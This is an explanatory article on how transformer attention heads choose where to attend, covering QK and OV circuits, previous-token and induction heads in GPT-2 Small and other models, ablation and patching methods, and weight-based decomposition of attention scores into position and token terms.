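# Attention patterns as evidence of a head's algorithm: position, grammar, token identity and the model's own prediction

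## What is an attention pattern, and what can explain one?

An attention pattern is a table of numbers from inside a transformer, the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models. A model has hundreds or thousands of small components called attention heads, and each head produces one table for each piece of text. Each row of the table represents one position in the text, and its numbers are the proportions in which the head draws information from that position and the ones before it.

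In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer and briefly remarked that many of its heads seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentence. People have sorted heads by their patterns ever since. A recent overview, *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), lists local heads (most weight on nearby tokens), positional heads (a fixed offset, such as the previous token), syntactic heads (weights that follow sentence structure) and broadcast patterns, in which most positions attend to the first token or a special token.

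These labels are useful, but "positional" and "syntactic" also imply why a head attends where it does, and the table records only where it attends. The difference matters in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, because a head that attends to the expected word for an unexpected reason may behave quite differently on other text.

### One row, computed by hand

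A language model works on tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. A token usually includes the space before the word, so " love" below is a single token. The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. In the simplest designs, it then adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the text (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). The sum is the initial state of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads are the only parts of a layer that move information between positions, so anything the vector at " and" contains about earlier words came through them.

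At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The position that is doing the reading, the destination, contributes its query. The position it reads from, the source, contributes its key and its value. The attention score between the two is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length d:

score = (query · key) / √d

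Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that large dot products would leave the training signal extremely weak. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

This example uses the last four tokens of "All's fair in love and", with " and" as the destination. The query for " and" is (2, 1, 0, 1), so its length d is 4 and √d is 2. These are toy values; GPT-2 Small, where researchers have studied many of these heads, uses queries and keys of length 64.

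| Source | Key | Query · key | Score | e^score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " fair" | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| " in" | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| " love" | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 |
| " and" | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |

The last column is one row of the attention pattern. The other rows come from the same calculation with different queries. In every row, a causal mask sets the score of each source that comes after the destination to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Without the mask, a model in training could look up the next word. The mask doesn't affect the last row of this four-token text, because no token follows " and", but it makes the row for " fair" (1, 0, 0, 0) whatever its query is. If " war" came after " and", the mask would give it zero weight, and the weights in the table would not change.

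A source's weight can change even when its score does not. If the score of " fair" rises from 1 to 3 and the score of " love" stays the same, the weight on " love" drops from 0.76 to 0.46, because the weights must sum to one. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to break scores into parts. It lists this dependence between sources among the method's limits, because explaining why a head attended to one position may also require explaining why it did not attend to the others.

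### Where a head reads and what it writes

So far the values have played no part. Once the weights exist, the head averages the values in those proportions, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the destination. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rearranged this arithmetic so that two separate jobs become visible. Write x for the residual stream, i for the destination, j for the source and A for the attention pattern. Multiplying the query and key matrices together gives a single matrix W_QK, and multiplying the output and value matrices together gives W_OV. Then:

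score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

The QK circuit, built around W_QK, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, built around W_OV, determines what it writes once it attends somewhere. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once, saving every attention pattern, and then running it again with those patterns frozen. In the attention-only models they studied, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, and all the remaining behaviour comes from the OV side.

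The split also limits what one head can do. In a one-layer model, the destination token affects how much the head reads from a source, but not what the head then writes from it. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and "keep" promotes both "mind" and "bay", so the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They found errors of this kind frequently. In deeper models the formulas are still separate, but x contains the output of earlier layers as well as the token and position, and both circuits may use that output.

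To see how a head's output changes the prediction, we also need the unembedding matrix, which converts the last state of the residual stream into one number per vocabulary entry, called a logit. A softmax over the logits gives the probabilities of the next token. Suppose that before some layer the state at " and" corresponds to a logit of 3 for " love" and 2 for " war". If those were the only two candidates, " love" would have a probability of 73%.

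Suppose we add a head with the attention row computed above, which puts 0.76 on " love". Its OV circuit adds 4 to the logit of " love" for a full unit of attention to that token, and the other source tokens contribute nothing. The head therefore adds 0.76 × 4 = 3.04 to the logit, which raises the probability of " love" to 98%. If we instead add a head with the same queries and keys but flip the sign of W_OV, it has the same attention pattern but subtracts 3.04, which lowers the probability to 12%.

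Real models contain such pairs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, both numbered from zero, so 10.7, also written L10H7, is head 7 in layer 10. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 attend from the last word to "Mary" and raise its logit, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

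Wang and colleagues checked that this was a property of the weights and not specific to a few sentences. They took the residual stream at a name, passed it through a head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix, and counted how often the same name was among the five highest logits. It was there more than 95% of the time for each of the three promoting heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the two suppressing heads, they reversed the sign of the OV matrix and got 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

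The OV circuit is usually called the mysterious half of an attention head. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) describes the QK circuit as already legible, since anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it, and redesigns the value side to make that readable too. The plot does show where a head reads, but it shows only the QK circuit's output. To explain a high score, we also need to know what the two input residual-stream vectors contained and which parts of them W_QK matched to each other.

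### Three tools for looking past the pattern

The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at any layer by the unembedding matrix to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. It is more a useful trick than a measurement because, as Jurafsky and Martin note, the intermediate states weren't trained to be used this way. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that, on one passage, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, and it gave sensible readings where the logit lens failed.

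Analysts also apply the logit lens to the output of a single head, with mixed results. The outputs of the name-promoting heads in GPT-2 Small decode into names. Oskin applied the lens to a conventional model that had continued "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The outputs of the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, decoded into coherent groups of tokens, such as superlatives. The outputs of the attention heads decoded into incoherent tokens, with "worst" ranked below 44,000th. An unreadable result is therefore weak evidence that a head does nothing.

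Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures the damage. The crudest version replaces the head's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, and they note that zero is arbitrary because later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant. They used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the head's average output over a reference set of texts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set matters a lot. For example, if the set contains sentences with random names, the average output of a name-copying head still indicates that there is a name, but not which one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favors resample ablation, which substitutes the head's outputs on other inputs and averages the effects, because each substitute is an output the network actually produces.

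Patching, which copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another, is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Copying in activations from "The Louvre is in" and checking whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome" locates the components that handle the landmark. Copying from an Italian version of the prompt would locate the components that respond to the language. A positive result means that the patched activations carry the difference between the two prompts, so patching misses components that do the same thing on both, even important ones.

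The direction in which activations are copied between prompts also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that responds to the combination. Their second prompt consists of random words. Copying the activations of either the head or the neuron from the random prompt into the "Nobel Peace" prompt spoils the answer, so both are necessary. In the other direction, restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Someone who ran only the second experiment would wrongly conclude that the head was irrelevant.

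Ablating a head can show that its output matters, but not why it attended where it did. To investigate that, researchers can intervene further upstream by patching the query alone or the key alone, leaving the value unchanged.

### What counts as an algorithm

Researchers say that a head runs an algorithm when a rule predicts its behaviour on inputs they have not tried. The standard example is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes its rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If the current token occurred earlier, the head attends to the token that followed it there and promotes that token as the next one. The rule holds for any A and B, even pairs that never appeared side by side in the training data, which a memorised table of common word pairs could not cover.

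Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, to distinguish them from heads that merely attend to plausible next words. In ordinary prose, both kinds of head would often attend to the same token, but random text has no plausible next words for the second kind to attend to.

A complete rule describes both what a head reads and what it writes. "Attends to the previous token" describes only the QK circuit and, as the name heads show, such a description is compatible with opposite effects on the output. The description of what the head reads must also use the right variable, because two rules that use different variables can agree on every sentence in a sample and differ on the next one.

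### Four explanations of one weight

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "All's fair in love and", in which a head puts most of its attention at the token " and" on " love". At least four rules fit this pattern.

Distance may explain the pattern. " love" is the token just before " and", and the head may always attend to the previous token. The score would then depend on the gap between destination and source, i − j, and be highest when the gap is 1, regardless of which tokens are at the two positions.

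The head may instead respond to token identity, meaning which vocabulary entry is at a position. In the broad form of this hypothesis, the head attends to " love" from any later token, and in the narrow form, the particular pair of " and" and " love" produces the high score. In both forms, the score depends only on the tokens, not on the distance between them or their grammar.

The head may instead follow syntactic position, meaning a word's grammatical role rather than its place in the string. Here, " love" is the noun that "and" joins to whatever comes next, so the head would be attending from a conjunction to the first of the joined items. If the score depends on that grammatical relation, any other noun in the same role should attract the same attention, including one several tokens back.

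The remaining possibility is that the head attends to any token in the context that matches the model's current prediction, which we can call prediction-context overlap. This is easy to miss because the text doesn't show what the model is predicting. At " and", the earlier layers may already be predicting that " love" will come again, since repeating a recent word is a common guess, even though the proverb continues with " war". In a head of this kind, the attention score for a source token rises with that token's provisional logit at the destination. Token identity matters only relative to the prediction, so " love" attracts attention while the model is predicting " love" and stops attracting it when the prediction changes. L10H7 in GPT-2 Small is one such head, and it attends to the predicted token in order to suppress it.

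All four rules are possible because the residual stream can carry the information each one needs. It contains the token and its position from the start, and earlier heads can bring in information that the model uses to work out grammatical roles. Jurafsky and Martin observe that the vector at a position usually represents the current token in the early layers and the following token in the late ones. A query in layer 10 at " and" can therefore depend little on the word "and".

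One row of weights is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, and more ordinary sentences may not help much, because the properties often occur together. The word before "and" is very often one of the things that "and" joins, and the model often predicts that a recent word will appear again. The explanations predict different weights only on texts where these properties don't coincide, and someone usually has to edit texts to create such cases.

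Several of these explanations can apply to the same score. If the vectors at the destination and the source are each a sum of parts, multiplying out the formula makes the score a sum too, with one term for every pair of parts, one from each vector. Kamath and colleagues computed these terms for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary". The heads that retrieve "Sue" had high scores for at least two independent reasons: "Sue" was the token after "Mary", and it was part of an aunt's name.

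The score of 3 for " love" in the table could likewise be 1 for distance plus 2 for the match with the prediction. Without the distance term, " love" still gets the largest weight in the row, but the weight falls from 0.76 to 0.53. An analyst who checked only which token had the largest weight would see no change, and might wrongly conclude that distance had no effect.

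## How do previous-token heads and induction heads choose where to look?

Previous-token heads and induction heads are the best-understood kinds of attention head, and they often work as a pair. A previous-token head attends one position back, regardless of the token there. An induction head attends based on a relation between tokens, and it usually depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer for the information it needs. These descriptions predict much of what the heads do, but both kinds are somewhat more complicated than their attention patterns suggest.

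### The induction circuit, step by step

Suppose a text has " purple" at position 3, " lamp" at position 4, and " purple" again at position 20. In the notation [A][B] … [A], " purple" is A and " lamp" is B. At position 20, an induction head should attend to position 4 and promote " lamp".

First, a previous-token head in an early layer attends from every position to the one before it. At position 4, it attends to " purple", and its OV circuit adds a transformed copy of that token to the residual stream. The vector at position 4 now encodes both " lamp" and the fact that " purple" came just before it.

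In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token, " purple", and compares it with the key at every earlier position. The keys come mainly from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 4 represents " purple" and matches the query. The OV circuit then reads " lamp" from position 4 and raises that token's logit at position 20.

Elhage and colleagues call this key composition, because the output of one head becomes part of another head's key. (An earlier head can also feed a later head's query or value.) The formula for the attention score shows what it achieves. Write e_A and e_B for the vectors of the two tokens and W_prev for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. If we ignore positions and all other contributions, the vector at " lamp" is e_B + W_prev e_A and the vector at the second " purple" is e_A. The induction head's score between them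 is then:

score = (e_Aᵀ W_QK e_B + e_Aᵀ W_QK W_prev e_A) / √d

The first term compares " purple" with " lamp" and should be small, because the rule has to work for any A and B. The second term compares " purple" with " purple". If the combined matrix W_QK W_prev gives a high score whenever the same token is on both sides, this term picks out the right position for any repeated token.

Suppose a match scores 6 and everything else scores 0. Position 20 has 20 possible sources, including itself, so " lamp" gets a weight of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 19), or about 0.955. If we change the first " purple" to " green", the score of " lamp" drops to 0 and its weight to 0.05, although " lamp" hasn't changed or moved. Real induction heads don't usually spread their attention evenly when there is no match. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, they attended to the first token and contributed almost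 nothing.

Several experiments support this account. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, to look up labels in a list of item–label pairs. When they multiplied out its weights, they found that the first layer mostly matched each position to the previous position, and the second mostly matched the current token to the token the first layer had retrieved.

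GPT-2 Small is a harder case because it has many more heads. Wang and colleagues used path patching, which changes what one component passes to another while holding its other routes fixed. In their sentences about Mary and John, "John" is A and the word after its first mention is B. They replaced each earlier head's contribution to the induction heads' keys at B with its contribution from a sentence with different names. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 mattered most, and both attend mainly to the previous token. Patching the induction heads' queries had no significant effect, which counts against a variant, suspected in GPT-2, in which the query carries a position.

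In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) removed the two previous-token heads from a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters. This cut one induction head's average attention to the correct token from 0.70 to 0.01. They also wrote the circuit by hand into a randomly initialized model, using measurements from the trained model but none of its weights. Before any training, the four hand-written induction heads put between 74% and 81% of their attention on the correct token. This is unusually good evidence that the mechanism is sufficient to direct an induction head's attention, at least for exact repeats that the head can recognise from one preceding token.

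### Why one layer is not enough

An attention score depends on only two vectors, one at the destination and one at the source. In the first layer, the vector at " lamp" contains " lamp" and perhaps its position, but nothing about " purple", so no choice of query and key matrices can match on " purple" there. Adding a second head to the same layer doesn't help, because heads in the same layer can't use each other's output.

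A one-layer model can learn that " lamp" often follows " purple" in its training data, or attend from " purple" to an earlier " purple", but it can't attend to whatever token followed that earlier " purple" in the text.

Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the keys the missing information directly. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at a position with the key at the previous position:

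new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Each head has its own learned proportion s, between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens, an ability that ordinary one-layer models barely develop. Deeper models developed it earlier in training than usual. So the second layer seems to matter because it lets the key include the preceding token, and a model that gets this information another way can develop the ability without a second layer.

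### Scoring heads on repeated random tokens

To find these heads, researchers feed a model a sequence of n random tokens followed by the same n tokens again. Write A(i, j) for the attention weight from position i to position j. The two scores are averages over particular cells of the attention pattern:

previous-token score = average of A(i, i − 1) over all positions i after the first

induction score = average of A(i, i − n + 1) over positions i = n + 1 to 2n

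In the second half, the earlier copy of the current token is n positions back, so the token that followed it is n − 1 positions back. The induction score, also called the prefix-matching score, measures only where the head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to.

Using random tokens excludes heads that merely attend to plausible next words, and it also makes the previous-token score more informative. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in the open model Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to a special token at the start of the text. This head would look somewhat like a previous-token head on dialogue full of contractions, but it should score close to zero on random tokens because very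 few of them are apostrophes.

If the test uses only n = 100, the correct source is always 99 positions back, and a head that attended 99 positions back regardless of the tokens would get a perfect induction score. Such a head would be strange, but it is easy to rule out by varying n.

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. They had already picked their candidate heads using the name sentences, so this checked those heads on very different text. They also computed a score for duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token.

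| Score | Source, seen from position i | Heads from the name circuit | Rank in GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | i − 1 | 4.11 and 2.2 | the two highest |
| Induction | i − 99 | 5.5 and 6.9 | among the top five |
| Duplicate-token | i − 100 | 3.0 and 0.1 | among the top three |

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the 20 heads that contributed most to the correct next token, so they also met the copying requirement.

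The procedure has hardly changed since 2022. In November 2026, Fittschen and colleagues used 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. They counted a head as an induction head if its induction score exceeded 0.3 and as a previous-token head if its previous-token score exceeded 0.5. A randomly initialized model scored about 0.006 on induction, so a head is very unlikely to pass the induction cut-off by chance. The exact cut-offs are still conventions, because scores vary continuously. In GPT-2 Small, 69 of the 144 heads attend more, on average, to the previous position than to any other relative position, but most people wouldn't call all 69 previous-token heads.

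### Same kind of line, different causes

On repeated random tokens, both kinds of head produce a diagonal line in the attention pattern, at different offsets. Editing the text shows that the lines have different causes. If we insert ten tokens between " lamp" and the second " purple", the induction head should still attend to " lamp", now ten positions further away. If we change the first " purple" to " green", the induction head should stop attending to " lamp", while the previous-token head should still attend to the token just before the current one.

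The induction head's score depends on whether the destination token is the same as the token just before the source. Simple token identity doesn't explain this either, since the head has no general preference for " lamp" and doesn't need to have learned the pair " purple" and " lamp". The only distance that matters is the single step between the source and the token before it, which the previous-token head already handles.

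In some models, we can see this division of labour inside the queries and keys. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, instead of adding a position vector to the residual stream. Typically the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, and the slowest by about one ten-thousandth of a radian. Only the difference between the query's angle and the key's angle affects the dot product, so the rotation contributes information about the distance between the two tokens, not their absolute positions.

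In the induction heads that Fittschen and colleagues examined, the 12 slowest of 32 pairs held 84–88% of the query and key strength (measured as squared length), and the 8 fastest held only 2–3%. Slow pairs hardly turn over short distances, so they are suited to comparing tokens regardless of the distance between them. The previous-token heads depended on the fast pairs.

### How a head finds the previous position

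With rotary embeddings, a head can find the previous position without reading anything about the tokens. It needs a query that is the same everywhere and a key that is the same everywhere. Each pair p then contributes a wave that depends only on distance, and the head can line up all the waves so that they peak one position back:

score(i, j) = Σₚ aₚ cos(θₚ (i − j − 1))

Here θₚ is the angle the pair turns per token and aₚ is the pair's strength. One pair is not enough to single out the previous token, because its wave repeats. The fastest pair contributes its full strength at a distance of 1, but also 96% of it at a distance of 7. In the model that Fittschen and colleagues used, the next pair turns by 0.75 radians per token and contributes −21% of its strength at a distance of 7. When several fast pairs add up, only the peak at a distance of 1 stands out.

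Barbero and colleagues found that the previous-token heads in Gemma 7B rely on these fast pairs. Fittschen and colleagues found the same pattern in head 1.8 of their own model, where removing the 8 fastest pairs lowered the previous-token score from 0.99 to 0.08, while removing the 12 slowest lowered it only to 0.75. The slow pairs reduce the attention score of every source by about the same amount, which cancels the smaller positive contributions that the fast pairs make at distances beyond 1.

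In this model, the constant query and key came mostly from the feed-forward part of the first layer. Setting that part's output to zero reduced the head's score to 0.03, while mean ablation, which kept the constant part of the output, left the score at 1.00. "Attends by distance" almost completely describes this head's QK circuit.

GPT-2 Small works differently. It adds a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions to the residual stream, but its previous-token head 4.11 does not seem to rely on looking up the vector for the position before its own. An informal forum investigation averaged the position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions shared the same vector. The head's attention pattern barely changed, and the model could still repeat earlier text correctly.

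The missing information comes from the causal mask. Some early heads spread their attention roughly evenly over the text so far, and because the mask hides later tokens, each position averages over a slightly different stretch. Their output therefore changes gradually along the text, which gives later layers a second position signal. Stopping every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3 disrupted the pattern of 4.11, even with the original position vectors in place.

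Heads such as 2.2 and 3.3 use this signal indirectly. Their scores are higher for later positions, at least nearby, so they would attend to future tokens if the mask allowed it. They also give low scores to tokens that match the current one, which rules out the current position and leaves the previous token as the latest one available.

For example, suppose the scores for the tokens three, two and one positions back are 1, 2 and 3. The current token would score 4, but the penalty for matching itself lowers this to 0. After the softmax, the previous token gets a weight of 0.64, and the other three share the rest. This pattern is fairly blurry, and so are the real ones. Head 3.3 gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all the other tokens combined.

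Head 4.11 is much sharper, with a ratio of about a hundred to one, and it seems to use another method. Its scores are high at the previous position, instead of rising towards the present and dropping at the current token. The investigator blurred the second position signal, again in groups of ten, just before each head read it. This badly damaged the pattern of 2.2 but had little effect on 4.11, probably because 4.11 combines information that 2.2, 3.3 and several similar heads have already written. So the two heads with the highest previous-token scores in GPT-2 Small find the same position in different ways, and the score doesn't reflect this difference.

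The early heads' method also has a weakness when the previous token is the same as the current one, because the penalty for matching then applies to both. Head 4.11 has trouble in the same situation, presumably because it relies on the early heads.

Barbero and colleagues proved that a head without any position encoding cannot reliably attend to the previous token. Their counterexample uses repeated tokens. In the extreme case, where a text repeats a single token throughout, every key is identical, so the head gives every available source the same weight. The causal mask can supply position information only if the tokens or their position vectors differ.

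Another experiment in the forum investigation connects 4.11 to induction. The prompt asked GPT-2 Small to repeat earlier text in which " ninja" came before " turtle", and the model predicted " turtle" with 99% probability. The investigator then redirected 4.11 so that it wrote the information about " ninja" at " pirate" instead, and doubled the head's output. This changed the model's prediction to 65% for " pirate" and 26% for " turtle". Without the doubling, little changed, perhaps because the other previous-token heads were still supplying the right information.

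### Where the simple rule breaks down

Even a previous-token head's attention can depend on token identity as well as position. An undated blog post, *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, tested the two inputs separately for such a head in a two-layer model with no feed-forward layers. With position vectors alone, the head put essentially all its attention on the previous position. With token vectors alone, it put all its attention on the special token that marks the beginning of the text. With both, it split most of its attention between those two places, and the positions on either side of the previous token received about 0.07 each.

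The post also reports a case in which induction failed altogether. The special token is normally at position 0. When [A][B] came directly after it, the model gave B a probability of 0.055 after a later A. When the special token was missing and the first A was at position 0, that probability was 0.0000072, more than 7,000 times lower. The induction head's attention changed accordingly.

With position vectors alone, the previous-token head couldn't attend from position 1 back to position 0, but its pattern seemed normal when token vectors were included. The fault may therefore lie in what the head writes or in how the induction head reads it. The special token was probably always at position 0 during training. Whatever the cause, the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] has an exception that depends on absolute position, and tests that always start with the special token will miss it.

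A companion post, *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, tested the same model on sequences where A has two different continuations, as in [A][B] … [A][C] … [A]. The rule as stated doesn't determine whether the model should predict B or C. The first A stayed at position 2 and the last at position 12, while the middle one moved from position 4 to position 10, with results averaged over 2,000 random sequences for each arrangement. The model gave B and C about equal probability when the middle A was at position 7 or earlier. When it was closer to the end, C became clearly more likely and B stayed about the same. The induction head also attended more strongly to C when C was recent. As a test, researchers sometimes replace the real attention pattern with an idealised one that treats all matches alike, which would leave out this recency effect.

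The induction head's preference for later positions remained when position vectors were removed entirely, so those vectors aren't needed to produce it. It also remained with all but one of the first-layer heads switched off. The post suggests that the preference is a side effect of averaging. A head that spreads its attention evenly over n unrelated vectors of equal length writes an average whose length is about 1/√n of theirs. That is 0.71 at the second position and 0.14 at the fiftieth, so the average contributes less to later keys. This would let the induction head distinguish earlier from later positions without position vectors, though it doesn't explain why a smaller contribution should attract more attention instead of less.

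## Can a head's weights show whether it follows position or token identity?

The previous-token and induction scores come from feeding text to a head and recording where it attends. We can also read the head's weights without running the model. These weights are the parameters set during training, as distinct from attention weights. In the first layer, they determine the score for every possible pair of tokens and positions, including combinations that nobody would think to test. If the model adds position vectors to token vectors, as GPT-2 does, we can use the parameters to separate the effects of position and token identity almost exactly. The separation is less clean in later layers and in models with rotary embeddings.

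### Four terms in one score

When the first layer reads it, the vector at position i is the sum of a token vector eᵢ and a position vector pᵢ. Multiplying out the attention score then gives four terms:

score(i, j) = (eᵢᵀ W_QK eⱼ + eᵢᵀ W_QK pⱼ + pᵢᵀ W_QK eⱼ + pᵢᵀ W_QK pⱼ) / √d

The token–token term depends only on the identities of the two tokens, and the position–position term depends only on their positions. Through the token–position term, the source positions a head attends to can depend on the destination token, so a comma could attend further back than other tokens do. Through the position–token term, the source tokens it attends to can depend on the destination position.

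For any one destination, eᵢ and pᵢ stay the same. The two terms that contain eⱼ then vary only with the source token, and the two that contain pⱼ vary only with the source position. The score is therefore a token part plus a position part. The softmax raises e to the power of the score, and since e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b, parts that add in the score multiply in the weight:

weight on j = posⱼ · f(tⱼ) / Σₖ posₖ · f(tₖ)

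Here f(tⱼ) is e to the power of the token part for token tⱼ, and posⱼ is e to the power of the position part. We can scale the position factors to sum to one because any common factor cancels.

Suppose the text is " the purple lamp", the destination is " lamp", and the head has a high token factor for colour words:

| Source | Position factor | Token factor | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
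| " the" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| " purple" | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.67 |
| " lamp" | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.29 |

The position factor is highest for the current token, " lamp", but two thirds of the attention goes to the token just before it, " purple", because " purple" has a larger token factor. The attention pattern alone would therefore suggest a previous-token head. If we swap the first two words, " purple" moves to a position with a factor of just 0.1, but it still gets the largest weight, 0.47, compared with 0.12 for " the" and 0.41 for " lamp".

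### Nearby tokens and split words in GPT-2

GPT-2 complicates this calculation because its queries and keys include bias vectors, which are constants that the model adds regardless of the input. The key's bias changes every source's score by the same amount, so the softmax cancels it. The query's bias adds two more terms that don't depend on the destination, one for the source token and one for the source position.

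LayerNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard size before it reaches the heads, is the more awkward complication. The scale depends on the token and position together, so their contributions no longer separate perfectly.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, kept LayerNorm in the formula and computed all six terms for GPT-2's first layer. They found that two position terms favour nearby tokens. The term from the query's bias rises steadily with source position, and the causal mask hides everything after the destination, so the most recent tokens score highest. The position–position term is wavy but also tends to be high for nearby tokens. After the softmax, the waves almost disappear and most of the attention is on the last few positions.

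They then checked this against web text, with the destination at position 500. Head 0.7 attended to the nearest tokens, as the position terms predicted. Head 0.1 attended mostly to the current token, which those terms did not predict. Its token–token scores range from about −50 to over 100 before the division by √d, while its position scores range only from about −40 to 0, so token identity dominates.

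The same method shows how the model starts to join the pieces of split words. GPT-2 splits " sapiens" into " sap" and "iens". Kamoda and colleagues fixed "iens" as the destination token and computed the token–token term for all 50,257 possible source tokens. " sap" scored highest in heads 0.4 and 0.7, and "Al", as in "Aliens", came second in head 0.7. When the destination was " Jackson", the highest-scoring source tokens in head 0.7 were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

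A few good examples could be luck, so they also compared the scores with how often pairs of tokens appear side by side in web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, head 0.7 scored 0.88. Head 0.1 scored 0.40, which makes sense because it favours copies of the current token, and the same token rarely appears twice in a row.

Head 0.7 needs both factors for this job. With the token factor alone, it could join "iens" to a " sap" from two hundred tokens earlier, and with only the position factor it would treat all neighbours alike. Kamoda and colleagues do not explain how the model avoids joining a token to its neighbour when the token is already a complete word.

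To see which terms mattered most, they removed each one in turn and measured how much the attention pattern changed. The two mixed terms, token–position and position–token, mattered less than the others. The term for the query's bias and the source token mattered a lot. In head 0.7, this term's correlation with token frequency was −0.68, so rare tokens attract more attention whatever the destination is. Someone looking only at the pattern might well mistake this for a relation between the source and destination words.

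LayerNorm also helps explain why so many heads attend to the first token of a text. The first position vector has an unusually large variance, so LayerNorm divides it by a larger number. Dividing a negative score by a large number brings it close to zero, which is high if the other scores are strongly negative. This effect depends on the token's position, not its identity. In long texts, the scores of nearby tokens can exceed the first token's score.

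### Positional kernels

The position factors alone are a useful description of a head. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, calls them the head's positional kernel. The kernel is roughly the attention pattern the head would have if every token in the text were identical. Gibson approximates the effect of LayerNorm so that the position and token parts separate completely. For the six first-layer heads studied in detail, this approximation typically moved about 5% of the attention to the wrong positions.

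All 12 heads in GPT-2 Small's first layer have one of three types of kernel. An informal write-up of the same analysis sorts them as follows:

| Kernel | Heads | Where the position factors are high |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | Roughly the last 5 tokens |
| Slowly decaying | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.10 | Roughly the last 50 tokens |
| Near-uniform | 0.5, 0.11 | The whole text so far |

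The kernels depend only weakly on the current token, and moving along the text mostly shifts them, so it is reasonable to speak of a head's kernel without specifying a destination.

A kernel can show differences between heads with the same label. Heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 all attend to earlier copies of the current token, but 0.1 and 0.10 attend more to recent copies, while 0.5 attends to near and distant copies about equally. A test that places every copy at the same distance would not show this difference.

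The write-up also measures how widely a kernel spreads, using 1 / Σⱼ posⱼ², which equals m for a kernel that is uniform over m tokens. The position factors in the " the purple lamp" example give 1 / (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49), or about 1.9, so that kernel is about as concentrated as one spread evenly over two tokens.

The spread matters because a source's weight also depends on the other tokens in the text, through the sum in the denominator of the weight formula. Gibson found that this sum is fairly stable within one kind of text for heads with a broad kernel and weak token preferences. Treating the sum as a constant makes each source's contribution independent of the other tokens.

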